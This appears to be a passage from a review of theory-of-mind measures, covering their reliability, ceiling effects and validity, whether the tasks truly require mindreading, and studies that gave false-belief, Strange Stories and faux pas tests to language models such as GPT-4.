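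They judged the nine by COSMIN (COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments). Reviewers who follow these standards first rate the quality of each study's methods, from very good to inadequate. Separately, they check whether the result was good enough, for example whether internal consistency reached 0.70. The two ratings often differ, for example when a careless study reports high internal consistency. The reviewers then combine the studies of each measurement property and grade the overall quality of the evidence.

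Poll and colleagues recommended an assessment if it met two conditions. It had to have sufficient content validity, which means that its items are relevant to the ability and cover it adequately. There also had to be at least low-quality evidence of sufficient internal consistency. Four of the nine assessments qualified:

- the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire in which people rate their own empathy and perspective-taking
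- the Theory of Mind Inventory–Self-Report Adult, another questionnaire about oneself
- the MASC, the film about four people spending an evening together
- parts 2 and 3 of the short form of The Awareness of Social Inference Test (TASIT), in which people watch actors in everyday scenes and answer questions about what they mean, think and feel

An assessment could receive one of these recommendations even if nobody had shown that children who score well one week also score well the next, or that high scorers get on better with other people. Poll and colleagues call for better evidence on content validity, structural validity (whether the items form the intended factors) and reliability.

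The list also contains surprisingly little for children. The MASC was originally a test for adults, and one of the questionnaires has "Adult" in its name. TASIT's short form was intended for people with traumatic brain injury, although researchers have since used it with autistic people and people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The age range of 5 to 21 is so wide that an assessment could qualify with evidence from students, which would be little help in testing a seven-year-old. Two of the four are self-ratings, which Yeung and colleagues excluded from their own review because self-ratings reveal so little about performance.

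Poll and colleagues did not consider tests that cover only thoughts or only emotions, or tests that appeared in fewer than three of their records. A good false-belief test could be missing from the list for either reason, so a test's absence doesn't mean that it failed.

### Younger children

Research on older children relies heavily on five tests, but research on preschoolers uses a great many. For *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020) searched databases from 1983 to 2019 and the catalogues of nine test publishers for measures used with children under six. They found 220 measures in 830 studies and sorted them into seven categories, such as emotions, desires, knowledge and beliefs, which they divided into 39 narrower abilities. They left out tests of imitation, joint attention, empathy and recognising emotional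 expressions because they regarded these as separate from theory of mind.

The number of measures is misleading because false belief is over-represented and some studies use only one or two items. Two items that correlate at 0.20 have a combined reliability (alpha) of only 0.33. Beaudoin and colleagues also found that researchers rarely used the tests in a standard way and reported little about reliability or validity.

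A good test can look unreliable when experimenters don't follow a standard procedure. Yeung and colleagues give the example of a 1996 study in which false-belief tasks seemed to have poor test-retest reliability. In 2000, Claire Hughes and others showed that the tasks were reliable when experimenters gave them in the standard way.

*Validity and Reliability of Published Comprehensive Theory of Mind Tests* (Ziatabar Ahmadi, Jalaie and Ashayeri, 2015) covers only English-language tests for preschoolers that combine several tasks. Beaudoin and colleagues point out that this excludes single tasks, which make up most of what researchers use. Fu and others published another review of children's tests in 2023, which Yeung and colleagues group with the work on early childhood.

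### Ceiling effects in adults

Yeung and colleagues examined whether the theory of mind tests that researchers use to compare individual adults are suited to doing so. In January 2022 they searched three databases for work published since 1978. Of the 9,434 different papers they found, 248 met their criteria. Studies had to test adults without a psychiatric or neurological condition, use a task rather than only self-ratings, and either report how scores correlated with something else or examine the quality of the test itself. The 248 papers contained 273 studies, with about 47,640 participants and 75 measures. Researchers had originally designed only 26 of these measures to detect differences between individuals.

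To compare tests with different scoring systems, the reviewers converted average scores to a percentage of the maximum possible score:

percentage of maximum = 100 × (average score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Scores on most tests start at zero, so this is the average score divided by the maximum. If adults average 14 out of 16 on eight Strange Stories, the result is 87.5 per cent. For each test, the reviewers then averaged these percentages across all the studies that used it.

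A common guideline is that a test can tell people apart if the average score is between 20 and 80 per cent. Yeung and colleagues were more lenient and counted only an average above 85 per cent as a ceiling effect. Even so, 29 measures had a ceiling effect on at least one of their scales, about half of those with enough information to judge. The average was 87 per cent on the Strange Stories, 86 per cent on the faux pas test and 72 per cent on the Eyes Test.

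The average adult in the sample scored 14 on those eight Strange Stories, two points below the maximum. The test therefore barely distinguishes a typical adult from an exceptional mindreader, although it can still identify adults who find the stories difficult.

The number of tests that show a ceiling effect depends on the cut-off. Of the eight most widely used tests, three have average scores above 85 per cent, and five have averages above the usual cut-off of 80. The Hinting Task, in which people explain what a speaker is hinting at, falls between the two, at 81 per cent. Averages also differ widely between studies. On the Strange Stories, they ranged from 55 to 99.5 per cent, probably in part because researchers chose different stories and scored them differently. A ceiling effect depends on both the items and the people tested, so researchers have to check for it in each new sample.

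Results can even differ within one test. On the Director task, adults were right about 97 per cent of the time on one kind of trial (two studies), but only 58 per cent of the time on trials with instructions that compare objects, like the one about the small candle (one study). These few results suggest that harder trials can keep adults from scoring near the maximum without a new kind of test.

The Eyes Test needs a different adjustment because a participant who guesses will get 25 per cent right on average. An average score of 72 per cent is therefore only about 63 per cent of the way from guessing to a perfect score. That leaves plenty of room for people to differ, but it isn't enough to make the test good, because unusual words and photographs that people interpret differently also keep the average down.

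### Reliability in different groups

Yeung and colleagues found no reports on the reliability of 30 of the 75 measures (40 per cent). Researchers had examined test-retest reliability for only six (8 per cent).

*Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, by Tsui and others, concentrates on the tests' reliability in people aged 16 or over. The reviewers searched five databases up to September 2023 and included 90 studies of 27 tests. The studies covered 15,599 people without a psychiatric diagnosis, 2,771 with schizophrenia and 690 autistic people. The reviewers pooled results separately for each group and combined only studies that used the same version of a test.

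The table compares the two reviews' findings for adults without a diagnosis. The numbers in brackets show how many reports of alpha each figure is based on.

| Test | Average score, % of maximum | Range across studies | Average alpha, Yeung and colleagues | Pooled alpha, Tsui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories | 87 | 55–99.5 | 0.68 (5) | 0.63 (1, revised version) |
| Faux pas test | 86 | 70–96 | 0.87 (7) | 0.89 (5) |
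| Hinting Task | 81 | 62–93 | 0.55 (6) | 0.55 (8) |
| MASC | 74 | 59–78 | 0.76 (3) | 0.78 (2) |
| Eyes Test | 72 | 58–86 | 0.68 (37) | 0.65 (31) |
| Triangles (appropriateness score; alpha for described answers) | 65 | 41–76 | 0.80 (1) | 0.54 (1) |

The reviews' close agreement on most tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because they probably include many of the same studies. A single report of a test's reliability can be a poor guide, since one study of the triangles test found a good alpha and another found a poor one.

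The faux pas test seems to have both a ceiling effect and excellent reliability. This can happen if most people do very well and a few do badly on story after story. Scores on the items are then correlated, but mainly because they separate the same small group from everyone else. Some researchers also score each question separately, and scores on questions about the same story are likely to be correlated for reasons unrelated to the other stories. The pooled reliability estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.96.

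For the Hinting Task, the pooled alpha was 0.71 in people with schizophrenia and 0.55 in people without a diagnosis, a statistically significant difference. Reliability falls when the people tested are more alike, so the test may be no noisier in the second group. If the error variance were 1 in both groups, and the true variance were 2.5 among patients and 1.25 among the others, reliability would be 2.5 / 3.5, or 0.71, for the patients and 1.25 / 2.25, or 0.56, for the others, very close to the pooled alphas.

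Other results in the meta-analysis fit this explanation. For both the Eyes Test and part 3 of TASIT, alpha was higher in samples whose scores varied more. Tsui and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of undergraduates in which a fifth of the participants reached the ceiling on the Hinting Task. The pooled correlation between Hinting Task scores on two occasions was also below the usual minimum of 0.70, at 0.53 in people without a diagnosis and 0.65 in people with schizophrenia.

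These pooled figures may be somewhat too high. The reviewers read 197 papers in full and excluded 61 because they reported no reliability. If researchers are more willing to report a good alpha than a bad one, the tests are less reliable in ordinary use than in the studies in the meta-analysis.

Reviewers sometimes disagree about which tests to recommend. The SCOPE project, a large evaluation of social cognition tests, recommended the Hinting Task for people with schizophrenia and autistic people, but no theory-of-mind test for people without a diagnosis. In a 2020 review, Gourlay and others judged a modified version of the Strange Stories satisfactory for healthy people of all ages. For adults, the ceiling effect is a good reason to side with SCOPE, at least if the aim is to rank them.

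### The Eyes Test

The Eyes Test appeared in 149 of the 273 studies that Yeung and colleagues reviewed, and no other test appeared in more than 33. Missing evidence is therefore harder to excuse for the Eyes Test than for any of the others.

Of 45 studies that examined the test's internal consistency, 22 found a value of at least 0.70, 16 found a borderline value and 7 a poor one. A 2022 meta-analysis by Kittel and others put the average alpha at 0.73 across several populations, higher than the 0.65 for people without a diagnosis. Tsui and colleagues suggest that combining clinical and non-clinical groups may explain the difference, but Kittel and others found that the proportion of participants with a diagnosis had no significant effect.

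An alpha of 0.65 is low for a test with 36 photographs. By the formula given earlier, it implies an average correlation of only 0.05 between photographs, whereas eight Strange Stories with an alpha of 0.68 would have an average correlation of 0.21. The Eyes Test thus gets most of its reliability from its length. The child version has only 28 photographs, and if they were as weakly related as the adult ones, its alpha would be about 0.59.

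Scores are more stable over time than this might suggest, with a pooled correlation of 0.71 between occasions. This may be because people have lasting difficulties with particular words or faces. Someone who doesn't know what "aghast" means in March probably won't know in April, which makes their score more stable but not a better measure of mindreading.

Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, examined how responses to the test's photographs relate to each other in nine existing non-clinical datasets of 558 to 9,267 participants. Neither of the two theory-based factor models they tried fitted any dataset well, and data-driven models with several factors fitted no better. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the poor fit. Internal consistency was acceptable in six datasets, but they caution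 that it is hard to interpret when the factors behind the scores are unknown.

The evidence on validity is more mixed. Yeung and colleagues reviewed studies that correlated the Eyes Test with other social measures. In 27 studies, all the correlations were strong enough to support the test's validity; in 7, only some were; and in 11, none were. The reviewers used a low threshold of 0.19 for a supportive correlation and counted questionnaires about autistic traits as well as tests. In 14 of 15 studies, the test separated groups that the researchers expected to differ, but this is weaker support than it seems, for the reasons given in the discussion of autism. Only two studies related scores to how people function socially, and their results conflicted.

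### Missing evidence and evidence against a test

Researchers had reported no validity evidence for 20 of the 75 adult measures, beyond the fact that they look like tests of theory of mind. Only nine measures had been checked for a link between scores and social functioning or relationships. Yeung and colleagues stress that measures without such evidence may still be valid.

No study in the review tested whether scores on the MASC or the triangles, two of the most widely used tests, correlate with social outcomes, so their criterion validity in adults is unknown. Two studies tested this for the Strange Stories, which are also widely used, and neither found support for the test's validity. This is weak evidence against the test, because the ceiling effect makes any correlation harder to detect and both results could be due to chance. If the true correlation were 0.20, a study with 173 participants,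 the average size in the review, would find a value below 0.19 about 45 per cent of the time.

The case against the Hinting Task as a measure of individual differences is much stronger than the case against the MASC. Its low alpha in adults without a diagnosis is based on eight studies, and its low test-retest correlation on four. More research is unlikely to show that the Hinting Task is suitable for this purpose, whereas one or two good studies could change our view of the MASC.

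The positive evidence needs the same caution. When two tests had several subscales, Yeung and colleagues counted the tests as related if any one correlation between them reached 0.19 in either direction. They chose this rule to give the most optimistic picture. In a sample of 100 people, a correlation between two unrelated scores will reach that size about 6 per cent of the time, and at least one of four independent correlations will do so about 21 per cent of the time. Under this rule, 63 of 93 reported correlations between tests passed. The 30 failures are more informative than the passes, because the rule makes passing easy.

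Unreliability explains only a few of the low correlations between tests. Among the eight most widely used tests, 18 of 27 correlations reached 0.19 before correction for attenuation, and 21 did afterwards. The rest may be low because the tests measure different abilities, because the people in the samples were very similar, or because some tests do not measure theory of mind at all. *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* raises this last possibility about most of the classic tests.

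How reviewers select studies also affects which evidence seems to be missing. Yeung and colleagues left out papers that only compared groups, so their counts understate the evidence of group differences. Because they required most studies to report a correlation, they could not count results that researchers found too uninteresting to publish.

### From adults to adolescents

The findings on adults matter for adolescents because researchers often give teenagers the same tests. The Strange Stories become too easy somewhere between childhood and adulthood. In the 2025 study by Devine and colleagues, children aged 8 to 13 earned 57 per cent of the points on five of the stories, compared with 87 per cent for adults across the reviewed studies. The sets of stories and the scoring differ, so we can't use these figures to work out the age at which the test becomes too easy. Researchers who find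 no link between the Strange Stories and friendship in sixteen-year-olds should report how many participants had nearly full marks before concluding that theory of mind no longer matters at that age.

A ceiling can also distort how an ability appears to develop. Suppose mindreading improves steadily from age 10 to age 20, but the test has no items hard enough to measure improvement after 15. Average scores will rise until 15 and then level off, as though the ability had matured. Individual differences will also seem to shrink, because the best mindreaders can't score any higher.

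Reliability figures don't transfer from adults to adolescents either. If teenagers differ more from each other than adults do, the same test will be more reliable with them, for the same reason given for the schizophrenia results. However, among people without a diagnosis, Tsui and colleagues found higher internal consistency in older samples for the Hinting Task and part 3 of TASIT. All their participants were at least 16, so this trend may not extend to younger adolescents. Each study therefore needs to calculate reliability in its own sample.

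In the study by Devine and colleagues, children's theory-of-mind scores correlated at 0.57 with their social adjustment. The lack of criterion evidence in adults doesn't cancel this finding, but it means researchers can't assume the link continues through the teenage years. Older adolescents choose their company more freely, so even a perfect test might predict their social lives less well.

Moving to a harder adult test solves the ceiling problem, but the test may show social situations that adolescents don't know. The MASC is hard enough to leave room for higher scores, and limited evidence suggests that its reliability is good. However, Yeung and colleagues point out that its characters are white, apparently middle-class Germans in their thirties, and that English-speaking participants usually watch a dubbed version. A fourteen-year-old may misjudge a remark at a dinner party because of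 poor mindreading or because they have no experience of dinner parties. To find out which, researchers would need to give the same participants the same kinds of question about scenes with adults and scenes with teenagers.

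## Whether the tasks require mindreading

People may be able to pass a test without thinking about anyone's mind, even if the test is reliable and its scores are related to children's friendships. Some researchers have therefore analysed the tasks themselves, looking for easier ways to reach the right answer. In their 2020 review, *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, François Quesque and Yves Rossetti concluded that most of the classic tests don't require participants to represent another person's mental state, and that some don't require them to represent any mental state at all.

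### Two criteria for a valid test

Quesque and Rossetti's first criterion, non-merging, is that a task must require participants to keep another person's mental state apart from their own. The same concern led researchers to test false beliefs instead of true ones. In *What are they all doing in that restaurant?*, Gabbatore, Bosco and Tirassa (2024) trace this concern to a commentary by the philosopher Daniel Dennett on Premack and Woodruff's 1978 paper.

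The second criterion, mentalizing, is that it must not be possible to pass the test using a simpler process. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), a set of tests for language models, gives the example of someone who sees a person laughing and says that the person is happy. This is closer to telling two images apart than to reasoning about a mind.

A test can meet one criterion without the other. In some comic-strip tests, participants choose the picture that completes a story. They have to work out what a character is trying to do, but they can often find the right picture by asking what they would do themselves.

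*Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* applies both criteria to 28 tests and versions of tests. Sixteen meet both, including the Strange Stories, the faux pas test and the MASC. Seven comic-strip and picture tests meet only the mentalizing criterion. The Eyes Test and four tests with moving shapes meet neither. These results are more favorable than Quesque and Rossetti's, probably because the list includes many newer tests that use films. The ratings are preliminary, and each yes or no applies to a whole test rather than to individual items.

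### Tests that use stories

In the ice cream story, the child knows that Mary has gone to the church, while John thinks she has gone to the park. The child's view differs from John's, so the story meets the non-merging criterion.

The mentalizing criterion is harder to meet. The correct answer is the van's original location, so a child who always names that location will be right. A matched story could have John overhear the ice cream man telling Mary about the move, which would make the church the correct answer. A child who always named the original location would then get half of the answers right across the two versions, no better than guessing.

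A rule about who saw or heard what is harder to exclude. The child can leave out any events that John missed and work out from the rest where Mary would go. This gives the right answer in both versions. To rule it out, a researcher could write a story in which John sees the event but misunderstands it. For example, he might watch from across the street as the man talks to Mary, and assume that the man is asking for directions. John would still think that Mary has gone to the park, but a child who only keeps track of which events John saw would answer "the church".

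The Strange Stories differ more from one another. The double bluff clearly meets the non-merging criterion, because the child knows where the tanks are and the captors are wrong about it, but a story about a figure of speech may involve no difference of opinion. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* reports that Quesque and Rossetti judged the test as a whole to meet both criteria.

A simpler way to answer the Strange Stories is to use knowledge of how people usually talk. A child who has learned that people praise presents they dislike can explain a white lie with "to be polite", without considering what the giver in the story believes. *Theory of mind*, a review of tests and mechanisms, lists the Strange Stories under "shared world knowledge", separately from tests of perceiving social cues or interpreting actions.

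Physical control stories don't rule out the use of learned social rules in place of mindreading. *Social Mind and Long-Lasting Disease*, a study of multiple sclerosis, used four of them alongside four mental-state stories, but someone who knows a lot about manners could do well on both sets. A better control would change only what one character believes. If the captors in the double-bluff story trusted the prisoner, he would have to say "by the sea" to protect the tanks. A child who has only learned that prisoners lie will predict "by the sea" whether the captors trust him or not. To get both versions right, the child has to consider what the captors expect.

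In the faux pas test, the child knows that the pie is apple and the uncle does not, so their views differ. But the child can answer the first question, whether someone said something they shouldn't have, by applying a social norm against criticising food that someone has made for you. *Theory of Mind in Bipolar Disorder* describes the test as reasoning about whether someone said something that another person might not want to hear, and knowing social norms helps a great deal with that.

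The later question about what the uncle knew is a better test of mindreading, but a child can answer "no" every time after noticing that a faux pas always involves someone who doesn't realise something. The existing control stories contain no offensive remark, so a child relying on norms will pass them too. A control story is needed in which the uncle makes the same remark as a deliberate insult, knowing that the pie is apple. The remark would break the same norm as the faux pas and differ from it only in what the uncle knew and intended.

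### Eyes and triangles

Participants in the Eyes Test have no view of their own to set aside. They choose a word for a photograph, and can do this by recognising a familiar expression. *Mentalising and depression* makes the same point about faces in general, that a person may recognise an emotion without forming any idea of what someone is feeling or thinking, or why.

The usual control question on the Eyes Test is whether the person pictured is a man or a woman. The multiple sclerosis study counted a participant's score only if the participant passed this check, but someone who passes it could still be doing the test by matching expressions to words.

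Vocabulary needs a separate control. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* tested 207 students and gave them definitions of all the answer choices, yet those with larger vocabularies still tended to score higher. Reading a definition of "pensive" may not help as much as already knowing the word. A test of the same words without photographs would show more directly how much of the score depends on knowing the words.

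To rule out that participants are only recognizing expressions, a researcher would have to show them the same photograph with different background information. A commentary on work by Conway and colleagues gives the example of a crying actor. Most people would say that the actor is portraying sadness, but the actor probably isn't sad. If participants had to say what the person really felt, first with no context and then knowing that the person was acting, they could not get both answers from the expression alone. But this would be a new test, because the existing one gives no information about the people in the photographs.

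The triangles raise a similar problem. Quesque and Rossetti argue that movement cues are enough to make people see intentions. A shape that closely follows another looks as if it is chasing it, and the viewer sees this directly and need not work out what either shape believes. The comparison animations, which show random drifting or simple chases, don't rule this out because their movements are different. A stricter control would keep the movements identical and change what one triangle could know. For example, the large triangle could approach the small one along the same path either from behind a wall, which looks like sneaking up, or in full view, which looks like a visit.

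If movement cues fully explained performance on the triangles, scores should be unrelated to the Strange Stories and false-belief tests. The 207 students' results are weak evidence against this, since their triangles scores correlated at 0.18 with the Strange Stories and 0.19 with higher-order false belief. The Eyes Test correlated with the same two tests at 0.08 and 0.11. Quesque and Rossetti can also reply that their criteria concern what a task requires, not what people do when they take it. Many students may have thought about the triangles' intentions even though they could have given a good description without doing so.

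### When people share the same view

The non-merging criterion is a sensible rule of evidence but would be a poor definition of mindreading. Two friends who are both annoyed about a late bus can each know that the other is annoyed. Gabbatore and colleagues call people "full-time mentalists". Someone chatting with an old friend in a pub understands her in terms of thoughts and feelings even when not reasoning about them, just as people see colours all day without thinking about colour. A test consisting entirely of disagreements leaves out most of this everyday understanding.

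The criterion does cover more than false belief. A tourist who asks a local the way to the station is relying on the local to know something the tourist doesn't. Their mental states differ, although nobody is mistaken.

Deschrijver and Palmer (2020), in *Reframing Social Cognition*, distinguish between inferring what another person thinks and detecting how well it matches one's own view. A test that depends on a mismatch may involve both, so a child could infer Sally's belief correctly and still fail because of trouble dealing with the conflict. Researchers could reduce the conflict by hiding the marble's new location from the child. But the child would then have seen the marble only in the basket, and could name the basket without considering Sally.

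Gabbatore and colleagues favour the Theory of Mind Assessment Scale, which they helped to develop. It is an interview of 35 to 40 questions about how people understand their own and others' mental states, and it lasts up to about an hour. Two trained judges rate the transcript. The interview covers far more of everyday mindreading than a set of false-belief stories, but it falls far short of the mentalizing criterion, because a fluent speaker can repeat what people usually say about feelings and the judges may not be able to tell this from insight.

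### Agreeing on terms

Whether a test requires mindreading also depends on what the word means. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024), Quesque, Apperly and colleagues tried to agree on a common vocabulary. Forty-five researchers took part, including Simon Baron-Cohen and Francesca Happé, who devised two of the most popular tests. Of the 45, 43 became co-authors. The work took six years, according to The Transmitter's *The case for redefining ‘theory of mind’*.

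The group recommends the term "mentalizing" for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, a definition that 90 per cent of the panel accepted. It reserves "theory of mind" for one way of doing this, "the use of folk psychological knowledge and heuristics", a definition that 80 per cent accepted. Quesque told The Transmitter that it makes more sense to describe people as more or less efficient at mentalizing, because a person either has a theory or lacks one, whereas tests produce a range of scores.

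Quesque and colleagues' new definition of mentalizing doesn't require the two people's mental states to differ, and it treats "self-other distinction" as a separate process. The definition also includes emotions, so a participant who calls a pair of eyes "worried" seems to be mentalizing, even though the Eyes Test fails both of the 2020 criteria. The definition and the criteria are compatible if the definition describes what mentalizing is and the criteria describe what it takes to prove that someone is doing it. But Quesque and colleagues also complain that researchers use one term for both attributing beliefs and sorting emotional faces, and their own definition does little to prevent this.

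No definition won unanimous support, and the paper states that co-authorship does not imply agreement with all of them. Eighty-two per cent of the panel supported replacing "mindreading" with "mentalizing", but Ian Apperly, a co-author, still used "mindreading" in the title of a 2026 paper.

### Learned rules

If theory of mind includes heuristics, some of the simpler routes may be mindreading. One of the group's examples of a heuristic is that mental states differ between people. "People who didn't see something happen don't know about it" looks like a similar heuristic, and adults use it constantly.

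*Minimal theory of mind* distinguishes theory-of-mind abilities from theory-of-mind cognition. If Hannah steals only when she can't see other people's eyes, she will usually go unseen, because people whose eyes she can't see usually can't see her. She has a theory-of-mind ability in the sense that she exploits a fact about what others perceive. But her rule is only about eyes, so following it doesn't require theory-of-mind cognition, which involves representing perceptions or beliefs as such.

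New situations can show whether Hannah understands seeing or only follows a rule about the direction of eyes. She might be told that a guard's eyes are open and facing her, but know that the guard's glasses are painted black on the inside. If she understands seeing, she should realise that she can steal safely, whereas if she only follows the rule, she should wait. In the same way, a child who uses "didn't see, so doesn't know" as a rule about knowledge should be able to cope with cases where someone looked but misunderstood, or found out by telephone. So a child who follows a rule may still be mindreading, depending on whether the rule refers to mental states and how well the child copes when the usual outward signs of those states are misleading.

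### Whether any test can exclude every simpler process

Each of the controls above removes one shortcut, but a critic can always propose a more elaborate one. For example, Hannah might have a second rule about painted glasses. A list of the correct answers would produce a perfect score on any fixed set of questions.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) make this point with the mirror test in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. A child or animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection, and touching the forehead counts as evidence that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognises itself, or that the test is invalid for children, who have no such program.

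The second criterion is therefore too strict if it means that no conceivable simpler process could succeed. It is more useful to ask whether a particular group of participants is likely to have a shortcut that works on these items. A seven-year-old hearing the ice cream story for the first time can't have memorised the answer, but may well have a rule about who heard what.

When a child passes tests that use a single kind of story, one rule may be a simpler explanation than an understanding of belief. But if the same child also explains double bluffs, tells blunders from insults and copes with characters who misunderstand what they see, a critic needs a separate rule for each, and an understanding of belief would then be the simpler explanation.

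Some tests are designed to compare reasoning about minds with reasoning about facts. In the EmpaToM, which Breil and Böckler describe, participants watch short videos of people telling stories about their lives, then answer multiple-choice questions about either the speaker's mind or facts. Both kinds of question require reasoning and have the same format, so a participant who does badly only on the questions about minds probably doesn't have a general problem with listening, memory or multiple-choice tests. But a participant who does well on both may still be using learned rules about what people in such situations usually think.

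## Human tests given to language models

Unlike a child who hears the ice cream story for the first time, a language model may have processed the story, the questions and the correct answers many times before anyone tests it. Developers train such a model on huge amounts of text, largely from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). They then usually train it further to follow instructions and to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly.

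A story test is easy to turn into a prompt, the text that a model receives. For *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues tested models in late spring 2023 by sending each one a short instruction to answer accurately in few words, followed by the story and the question. Each request was separate, so to ask a follow-up "Why?", they sent everything again with the model's answer. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, only continue a text, so the researchers replaced the question with an unfinished sentence, such as "Sally will look for the ball in the", and read the continuation.

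### The first scores

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. The May 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent of them, comparable with children aged three and a half. The January 2022 version solved 70 per cent, comparable with six-year-olds. Sébastien Bubeck and others concluded in 2023 that GPT-4 has "a very advanced theory of mind" (cited by Hu and colleagues).

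The later, published version of Kosinski's study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), was much stricter. Each task now had a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character was not mistaken, and reversed versions of all four. A model that always gave the false-belief answer would therefore fail. GPT-3 (November 2022 version) and ChatGPT-3.5 (March 2023) each solved 20 per cent of the tasks. ChatGPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75 per cent, and Kosinski again compared its performance with that of six-year-olds. That comparison is loose because it relies on children's results on other tasks. No child had taken these ones, which a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote for the study.

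The strict scoring makes the percentages hard to compare with those from other studies. Kosinski used 640 prompts, 16 per task, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve a task. If a model answered 90 per cent of prompts correctly and its errors were independent, it would solve only 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 per cent, of the tasks. To solve 75 per cent, it would need to answer about 98 per cent of prompts correctly. These figures are only a rough guide because real errors probably cluster in certain tasks, but a model that scored 20 per cent may still have answered most prompts correctly.

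Van Duijn and colleagues gave first- and second-order versions of the Sally-Anne test and seven Strange Stories to 37 children aged seven and eight. They gave another 36 children, aged nine and ten, the Imposing Memory test, which has true-or-false questions about facts and about nested mental states, such as what Helen thought Sam believed about her. They also gave the same tests to 11 models. GPT-4 did best, with nearly perfect scores on the Strange Stories and higher scores than the children on both Sally-Anne tests. It was also the only model to do well on the Imposing Memory test. Most of the other models did worse than the children overall, and none of the four base models reached the children's level.

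However, the children's scores were surprisingly low, averaging 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order test, which most children pass before they are six, and 0.225 on the second-order test. The children had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers, and two of the three points for each story were for explaining the answer. A child who correctly wrote "in the box" but gave no reason scored 0.33. Models have no trouble with typing, so some of GPT-4's advantage probably had nothing to do with mindreading.

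The way researchers ask a question also affects how well models do. GPT-3 did much worse in van Duijn and colleagues' study than in Kosinski's. The researchers think this is probably because they asked it open questions, while Kosinski had it complete sentences.

A 2024 study by Winnie Street and others compared models with adults on questions about more deeply nested mental states. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near adult level in that study.

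Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, also used adults as the comparison group. They gave five tests to 250 people, about 50 per test, and ran each test 15 times on each model in separate chats. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in April 2023 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, in October and November 2023.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
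|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near-perfect, like adults | Near-perfect, like adults | Near-perfect, like adults |
| Irony | Above adults | Below adults | Below adults |
| Hinting Task | Above adults | No significant difference | Below adults |
| Strange Stories | Above adults | No significant difference | Below adults |
| Faux pas | Below adults | Far below adults | Above adults |

Most of these tests are easy for adults, so a model can't outscore adults by much. On the Hinting Task, GPT-4 scored about 100 per cent and adults about 90. Another team, led by Eric Brunet-Gouet, found that GPT-4 scored only about 67 per cent. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) compares the two results and reports that GPT-4 needed additional prompts in the Brunet-Gouet study to give more accurate answers. A model's score therefore depends on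 the wording of the prompt and the rules for follow-up questions, which researchers have not standardised.

### Why GPT-4 did badly on the faux pas test

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just bought curtains for her new house. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The last question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. Strachan and colleagues based their scores on this question, to which the right answer is always "no". GPT-4 scored about 60 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for adults. GPT-3.5 got almost every story wrong. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on the other tests, answered every story correctly in 14 of its 15 runs.

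GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt. But when it got the last question wrong, it usually answered that the story did not make clear whether Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker knew. Answering that it is unclear is defensible, since the story never states what Lisa knew. People answer "no" because they assume that a friend would not insult someone's new curtains on purpose.

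Strachan and colleagues considered three hypotheses. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might produce the right explanation along with several others and be unable to choose among them. Or it might identify the right explanation as the most likely but not commit to it, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to avoid unsupported statements.

To find out, the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-3.5 improved greatly, though it still failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9 per cent of cases. GPT-4 now chose "didn't know" for every story, which suggests that it had been able to make the inference but would not commit to it. However, "didn't know" was always the right answer, so a model that chose it every time would also have had a perfect score.

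The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one, the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know the relevant fact, in another it suggested that the speaker did, and in the third it was neutral. The second version is close to the control proposed in the previous section for the apple-pie story, in which the uncle knows what is in the pie. Nine hundred people answered one question each, and the researchers collected 270 answers from each model in October and November 2023.

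GPT-4 chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, and "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge. People and GPT-3.5 did the same. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the neutral version from the one that implied knowledge. Its answers about whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have were even less discriminating:

| | Faux pas version: "yes" | Neutral version: "yes" | Version implying knowledge: "yes" |
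|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LLaMA2-70B therefore probably scored so well on the original test because it was biased towards finding a faux pas in any story. The published test's control stories would have exposed this bias, but Strachan and colleagues had used only stories that contained a faux pas.

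GPT-4's answers depended on the story, which is good evidence that it could make the inference. It was also much more hesitant than people. In the neutral version, 47 per cent of its answers expressed uncertainty, compared with 9 per cent of people's. The researchers could not examine how OpenAI's training had affected these answers, so their explanation for the hesitation is a guess.

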